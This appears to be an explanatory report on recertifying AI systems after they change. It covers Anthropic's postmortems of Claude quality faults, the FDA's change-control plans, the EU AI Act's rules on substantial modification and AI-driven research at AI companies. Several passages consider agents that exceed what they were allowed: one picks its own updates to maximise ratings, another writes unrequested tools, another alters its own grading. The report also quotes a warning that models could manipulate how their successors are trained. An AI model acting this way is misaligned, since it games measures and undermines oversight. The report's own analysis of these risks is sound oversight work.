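Answers can also get worse when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, none of which a fingerprint of the weights would have revealed.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation | 4 September |
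| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | 2 September |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next word sometimes failed | 26 August | The best word could drop out of consideration | 4 to 12 September |

Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. The decline did not show up in the benchmarks partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

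The routing fault was hard to detect because it initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If the right servers gave a good answer 80% of the time and the wrong ones 70%, the overall rate would fall only from 80% to 79.92%. A canary would need about 3.1 million requests in each group to detect that drop under the same error limits as in the refund examples (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm). If engineers could compare the two kinds of server directly, 230 requests to each would be enough. Recording which server handled each request would therefore help far more than enlarging the canary.

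The average also understated the harm to individuals. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

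By then all three faults were active, with different symptoms on different platforms. Users contradicted one another because some had problems and others had none. Engineers normally look for a release that coincides with the start of the complaints, then undo it and see whether they stop. Here the complaints had several possible starting dates, and undoing the faulty server setting on 2 September left the other two faults in place. Privacy controls also made diagnosis harder by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

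A workaround had hidden the third fault, a faulty shortcut, for months. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related bug, and they removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault in the shortcut could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. An agent that tidies its own code could easily make the same mistake of removing a workaround that looks redundant, because it may not know everything the workaround prevents.

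Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on the live service. The live tests are particularly useful for finding routing faults, which a test on a correctly configured server can't reveal.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

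1. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
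3. On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no decline. A broader set later included one evaluation with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now wants more employees to use exactly the version customers receive.

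Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, and Opus 4.7 found it only with access to the related code. Better AI reviewers could evidently catch some faults of this kind, but only if they can see how a change interacts with the rest of the system.

Anthropic has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions. It will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually and observe them for longer. This process is extensive for a change as small as one sentence about word limits, but that sentence affected every coding task.

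### Which failures a larger canary would cure

| Reason for failure | Clearest example | Would a larger canary help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Approval ratings rewarded GPT-4o's flattery | No, it would make the wrong answer more certain |
| Weak signal | Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | Yes, if the measure registers the worse answers |
| Overruled warning | OpenAI released GPT-4o despite testers' doubts | No, unless it produced evidence that changed the decision |

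A single release can fall into more than one category. GPT-4o's tests used the wrong measure, and OpenAI then overruled the people who had noticed something the tests missed. Claude Code's lower reasoning setting is a milder case of the third kind, because the tests showed the loss of quality and Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth it.

GPT-4o's flattery came to light about two days after the full release. A larger canary might also have exposed it, because more users would have written more complaints. But those complaints would have helped only if staff had read them and given them more weight than the approval scores, which would have favored the update.

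A brief canary could also have missed the Claude Code deletion bug, however many users it included, because the bug occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour.

### When models learn from their own answers

An odd fault at OpenAI comes closer to self-modification. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins to one reward signal that favoured metaphors about such creatures. The signal was meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

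The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI believes it grew stronger partly because models that had learned it wrote examples containing it, which were then used in further training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

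No evaluation had detected the problem. Staff first measured it because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but the online shop's agent could pass on a habit of promising refunds to later versions in the same way. Restoring last week's model would still leave the old conversations in next week's training data.

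If the agent also chose its own updates, it could try hundreds of versions and keep the one with the highest customer ratings, which would favour flattery more strongly than OpenAI's single trial did. Nobody would raise doubts about an update unless the shop assigned people to review it. Aylward's proposal form has a field for test results but none for a person's doubts. The shop could add one and require a specific test whenever somebody fills it in. It should also judge updates by a measure the agent was not trained to maximise, such as whether a separate reviewer who cannot see the customer's rating thinks each refund was justified.

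## Recertification in medicine: the FDA's pre-approved change plans

OpenAI decided for itself which tests the GPT-4o update had to pass, whereas a company that changes a medical device in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA reviews one version of a device, and the maker must generally file a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but almost any worthwhile retraining of a diagnostic model could be such a change. *Data over dialogue* (2025) discusses this as "the update problem", in which a regulator must license either only the version it tested or something that will keep changing.

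The FDA lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. When a maker applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress made it law in December 2022 (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details, and the current version, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

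A change can therefore take one of three routes. If it is too minor to need a submission, the maker records it. If it is significant and in the plan, the maker tests it as the plan requires and releases it. Any other significant change needs a new submission. The route depends on how the change could affect patients and whether the FDA has already considered it, whereas AIGA's classes depend on which component changes.

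### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes.

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares the changed device with the original version, which serves as a fixed reference like Lonkar's, and with the most recent version, to check that the change preserves recent improvements. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and abandon the change.

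The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. A short list of changes makes this much easier. Ten optional changes allow 1,023 modified versions, but the recommended assessment directly covers only eleven: the ten versions with a single change and the one with all ten.

### What a plan can cover

Plans can include improvements in measured performance, new sources of input and some changes in use, such as tuning a device for a group of patients it already serves, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including these four.

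| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard for the right answer |
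| Feeding-tube checker | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the monitor example, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity and finds that the model can now predict instability. Under AIGA, the agent would have to declare this new ability itself. The FDA's rule clearly applies once the maker wants to advertise the ability. It is less clear what should happen if the maker claims nothing new and doctors notice that the alarms come earlier.

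In the ventilator example, the retraining was in the plan, but the maker couldn't use the agreed method for deciding which answers were right, so it lost the exemption regardless of how good the results were. An AI agent that changes how its own answers are marked should likewise lose any advance approval.

### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. Version 1 uses only a CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if that information is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, IMVARIA, report the tests of this update in *Paired Validation of a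 Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

The researchers trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1 and tested both versions on 300 other patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 had to identify more than 30% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and rule out more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). The plan also required evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than ten percentage points from version 1.

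| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

Version 2 passed, but the gain was small. The two versions agreed on 290 patients, and judging from the figures, version 2 was correct on eight of the other ten. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did no great harm, but only weak evidence that it helped.

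In practice, the fixed minimum was much stricter than the permitted loss of ten points, which amounts to about eight of the 34 patients whom version 1 identified. To show at the usual 5% level that its sensitivity is above 30%, an update must identify at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 did. The minimum also stays the same for every later update, so a series of small losses can't lower it. The online shop could use a fixed minimum for its agent's fraud score too, though an agent that began far above the minimum could get much worse before failing.

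Testing many candidate updates on the same 300 patients would weaken the test, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The patients also came from only two American centres, 86% were white, and the data date from 2005 to 2018. The update might perform differently on patients scanned now.

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention the change plan and, after each update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It asks makers to consider letting users decline updates. It also asks whether makers will rerun old patient data on the new version and report differences that matter for care. This matters for Fibresolve, because version 2 gave a different answer for one patient in thirty.

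### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 pre-approved change plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%). Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices in total by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

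Public information about the devices is often limited. Only 73 of the 168 summaries reported patients' sex, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether an update has made a device worse for one group. There is even less public evidence about how devices perform after an update, and the Fibresolve study was done partly by people with an interest in the result.

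The main argument for change plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements to surgical AI. Delay can also harm patients if a device keeps making mistakes that its maker already knows how to fix.

### Objections to approval in advance

If a change plan promised only "improved performance", a company could change almost anything, so the FDA wants makers to link every planned change to a specific test. It must also judge each change before authorising the plan, and it can authorise a device without the plan if problems remain. The European Union has a similar exemption for planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. The FDA's precautions are sensible, but outsiders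 can't easily judge how strictly it applies them, because makers can leave trade secrets out of the public summaries.

Another objection is that the maker tests the update, decides whether it has passed and releases it. The FDA does not intend to review those changes again, even if the maker later returns with a new submission. Defenders can reply that ordinary submissions also rely heavily on makers' own tests, and that a plan at least sets the standard for passing before anyone knows the results. But under a plan, patients can depend on the new version before anyone outside the company has seen the results, which an ordinary submission prevents.

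A particular weakness is that a maker may repeat a failed test if its own analysis traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a scanner broke, but a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to find such a cause. Makers must keep records, and the FDA can act against those that break the rules, but it might not do so until after the update has reached patients. Requiring makers to send the FDA every failed result before trying again would help.

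Critics also worry that many small updates could add up to a very different device. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning. The patient-monitor example guards against this by requiring sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original device's, no matter how many updates have been made.

Drift could also spread from one company's device to another's. The usual way to get an AI device onto the American market is to show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called its predicate. If a rival could use the tenth update of a device as its predicate and then update its own device ten times, the next rival would start even further from anything the FDA had reviewed. The U.S. Code prevents this by allowing only the version before the planned changes to serve as a predicate.

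However, an updated device can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This resembles replacing the reference version in Lonkar's method. The FDA then looks at the device's current performance but doesn't plan to re-examine the earlier updates, so small losses in performance could become part of the new standard.

### Devices that adapt on their own

The law does not distinguish between updates that people install and updates that software installs. The FDA will consider plans for both, but it regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what those updates can change. By November 2024, the agency had authorised change plans for devices on all three main approval routes, but an FDA official said that month that it had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. The experience behind the guidance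 therefore came from updates that people controlled.

An AI system can also influence an update by choosing which candidate to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA expects sound reference standards and protected test data but sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. The paper proposes that when an AI judge selects an update covered by a plan, the maker should also document an independent clinical evaluation. That seems right, because AI judges can favour a certain style of answer. The paper acknowledges that the proposal still needs testing.

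The FDA is considering broader changes for generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not official guidance. The discussion paper's 26 questions extend to AI agents, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Under its approach, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

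Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would work best for devices whose mistakes soon become obvious. It would be riskier for a device like Fibresolve. In the study, surgical tissue was available to help confirm the diagnosis for 95% of patients, but doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on invasive tests. If they decide not to operate because of its result, they may never get the tissue that would have shown the result was wrong.

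### An agent whose changes nobody can list

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the change plan the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that keep changing after approval. But a plan is supposed to list specific changes, and an agent like Hope makes several unforeseen ones a day. For example, its operator could hardly have listed "add a guard against sending the same message twice" before anyone knew about the fault.

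The operator could instead approve a range of changes, much as the FDA suggests for automatic updates. The shop's plan might allow the agent to reword its questions to customers and retrain its fraud detector once a month on new refund claims. Each retrained detector would have to beat a fixed minimum score and stay close to the original version's results. Any new tool, higher refund limit or change to the tests would need new approval.

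This would work much better for the fraud detector than for the language model behind the whole agent. Fibresolve essentially gives one yes-or-no answer, so a few hundred patients with known diagnoses can test most of what matters about an update. A fraud detector that outputs only a probability is similar. The language model affects everything the agent does, so the shop should recertify the whole agent after replacing it, even if it planned the replacement a year earlier.

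The FDA lets the maker decide whether a change falls within the plan, partly because the maker has legal duties and can lose the right to sell the device. An agent has no such duties, so the shop should leave this decision to a person or to fixed rules, and seek new approval for any doubtful change.

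## Recertification in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets a company plan later changes to a system when the system is first assessed, much as the FDA's change plans do. But the Act covers many uses besides medicine, and for most of them no outside body has to approve the plan. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

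The online shop's refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so the Act would not require the shop to recertify it after a change, but an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. If the shop buys one from a vendor, the vendor is the *provider* and the shop, which uses the agent, is the *deployer*. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment, which Article 3 defines as demonstrating whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. These cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For a hiring system, the provider does the assessment itself.

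### When a changed system counts as new

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

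CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, applies the Act's definition of substantial modification to a retailer that uses an AI system to screen job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to assess its own staff for promotion, adds attendance records and analyses video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. Retraining on the latest year's applications could shift results between demographic groups, and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist could change the risk without altering any code or training data.

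The Act is also unclear about how certain the effect must be. Its definition covers a change that affects compliance, but *Recital 128*, in the preamble, covers one that "may affect" it. Preambles help courts interpret EU laws but can't override the articles. The difference matters for self-modification because nobody knows what most edits will do until someone tests them. Under the recital's wording, an untested edit to how the agent scores applicants would need a new assessment, while under the definition's, the vendor could test the edit, find no effect on compliance and carry on.

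A new assessment need not repeat every test. CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse test results for aspects of a product that a change did not affect. This would save a lot of work after an edit to one tool, but little after a model swap.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a hiring agent might plan to retrain it every month on new applications and set a maximum difference between the selection rates for men and women. Providers have an incentive to describe planned changes broadly, because each change the description covers may spare them a later assessment. The FDA can reject a vague plan before a medical device goes on sale, but a European authority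 might not see a hiring provider's plan until something has gone wrong.

A planned change to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and a second uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably exempt from recertification, but the alarm system's maker validated it on the old ratings, and it may perform worse with the new ones.

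Small updates could also add up to a substantial modification even if none of them qualifies on its own. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, consider periodic checks for this. Apart from these checks, CERRE would keep routine updates outside the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems.

It is also unclear whether a canary release can come before the new assessment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE explains that giving some users an updated version could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a test plan, registration and the subjects' informed consent. The vendor would be safer following those rules than assuming that a canary on 1% of applicants is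 exempt.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
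| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43's duty to repeat an assessment has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the high-risk chapter and Article 43 is in the fifth. The duty has no practical effect until the requirements that systems are assessed against begin to apply. Article 25, under which someone who modifies a system can become its provider, is in the third section and is therefore postponed.

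European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, has appeared. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The vendor could release its hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the assessment as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An agent that rewrites itself could lose this exemption within days. The vendor could not rely on planned changes either, because they have to be set out in an initial assessment, which the agent would never have had.

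### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents. Providers must document these models, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules are already in use. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Since then, the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and the resulting changes to their risk assessments, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

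In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, this fallback is 90 times lower than the normal threshold of 3 × 10²⁴.

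Lawyers and officials describe the threshold differently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats it as a fixed cutoff, with modifiers becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls it an "indicative criterion", and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case test in which exceeding the threshold creates a presumption. A company that stays below one third does not become a provider on the FAQ's reading, but on the other two a small but dangerous modification might still make it one.

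The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the developer later does to its model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer has duties throughout that life cycle, so the developer still needs a way to decide when a risk assessment is out of date.

### When the Code of Practice requires a new report

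The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, provides one. Companies can choose to sign it, and its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include:

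- a material change in the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation when it runs
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were materially inaccurate

A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

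The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act and confirmed that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission still presented the Code as the practical way to comply and had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

### Three changes to the hiring agent

The table applies each test to a change the hiring agent might make. The last column assumes that the model's developer runs the agent and has signed the Code.

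| Change | High-risk rules | One-third threshold | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a note that managers tend to reject applicants with career gaps | New assessment if the note affects compliance and the vendor didn't plan for it | Not reached, since there is no training | Update only if memories materially change the model's behaviour |
| Writes a tool that reads applicants' social media posts | New assessment very likely, unless planned | Not reached, since there is no training | Update if such tools materially increase what the model can do |
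| Fine-tunes its model on last year's hiring decisions | New assessment if it affects accuracy or bias beyond any planned limits | Not reached | Update if capabilities or behaviour change materially |

The high-risk rules depend on a change's effect, so two edits of the same kind can have different legal consequences. A note that an applicant prefers email would not matter, while the note about career gaps could put parents at a disadvantage. Repairing a tool that misreads dates would usually be maintenance, but adding a tool that collects new kinds of personal data would be hard to call maintenance.

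The fine-tuning would be far below the compute threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the agent trains it on another 10 million, the fine-tuning takes about a millionth of the original computation. Even if the agent repeated this every night and the total counted toward the threshold, it would take more than 900 years to reach one third of the original computation.

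### Where compute and risk disagree

Training that causes emergent misalignment can use far less compute than the threshold. Training on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code, at 1,000 tokens each, would use about two millionths of the threshold for the model above. The retraining in Irregular's experiment was almost certainly far below the threshold too. Direct edits to the weights, such as those GPT-6 Astra made to a small model, pose a further difficulty because they may involve no training run.

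The threshold can also apply to harmless changes. A company that used 40% of the original computation to teach a model Norwegian and other small languages would exceed it, even if the model became no more dangerous.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply and predictable. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts, and nobody can improve the figure by choosing easier tests. A criterion based on risk would require evaluations from thousands of small companies, most of which make harmless changes. This is a good reason to use compute to decide who must file a full set of documents, but not to decide which models need retesting.

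The high-risk rules will partly fill this gap in December 2027, when they will apply to the hiring agent however little computation a change uses. They will not cover the refund agent. If the shop fine-tunes that agent's model and the agent starts leaking addresses, neither set of rules would have required a new assessment first. The model's developer might not know about the change either, since CERRE considers it difficult or impossible for developers to monitor every use of a widely available model.

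### Responsibility for a change nobody ordered

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. If the hiring agent wrote its social media tool without being asked, someone must decide whether the modification was the vendor's or the shop's, because the agent isn't a legal person and can't become the provider.

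The vendor was already the provider and sold a system that could write its own tools. The shop set the task, gave the agent internet access and may have been the only one able to see the change. If the shop followed the instructions, the vendor is the better default for who is responsible for the change, because it could have limited what the agent could edit. The shop would have a much weaker case if it had switched on self-editing against the vendor's advice.

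If the shop becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system. The vendor must still give the shop technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the shop to tell the vendor about a modification.

Supervision could make the shop's legal position worse. A manager who approves each self-edit may look like the person making the modification, while a shop that lets the agent run unsupervised can argue that it made none. The Commission's guidelines could remove this incentive to avoid supervision by treating the decision to leave self-editing on as seriously as the approval of an individual edit.

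The law is even less clear if a general office assistant, asked to help fill a vacancy, starts ranking applicants without being told to. Article 25 also covers people who change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. But the Act defines that purpose by what the provider intended, and here nobody's intention has changed. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission's draft would extend high-risk classification to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help decide whether the assistant is high-risk, but not whether the vendor or the shop must assess it.

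Responsibility is easier to settle within one company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that signatories must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer that follows the Code should therefore have someone responsible for the risk from a self-modification, whether or not anyone ordered the change. The shop and the vendor could also agree in their contract who will check the agent's changes and who will pay for any new assessment, but a contract could not remove the provider's duties under the Act.

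## How AI companies check the successors their own models help to build

At an AI company, the current model can write training code, run experiments and help test the results. The next model then takes over those jobs and helps build the one after it. The company's research operation, made up of people, code and models, thus modifies itself, and each new model is a model swap within it. No model edits its own weights.

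People plan the switch from a model to its successor, unlike the swap that Irregular's agent made during a bug fix. But when the current model helps build its successor, a flaw in it could affect both the successor and the evidence that the successor is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies may have "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed".

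### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude also writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to the company's August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but says that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue.

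The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up a project. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

The best outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

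Bot Mutiny reports that METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

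Doubling the rate of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold.
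3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary speedup to around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up and her estimate depends heavily on the assumed square root. But if the speedup is roughly tenfold, reviewers working at their old pace would face what used to be a year's worth of research changes about every five weeks.

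### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under its current policy, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if models normally gain as much in a year as a ninefold increase in compute would give them, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in compute.

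Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. By then it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
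- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The report and the filing are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's future rate of progress.

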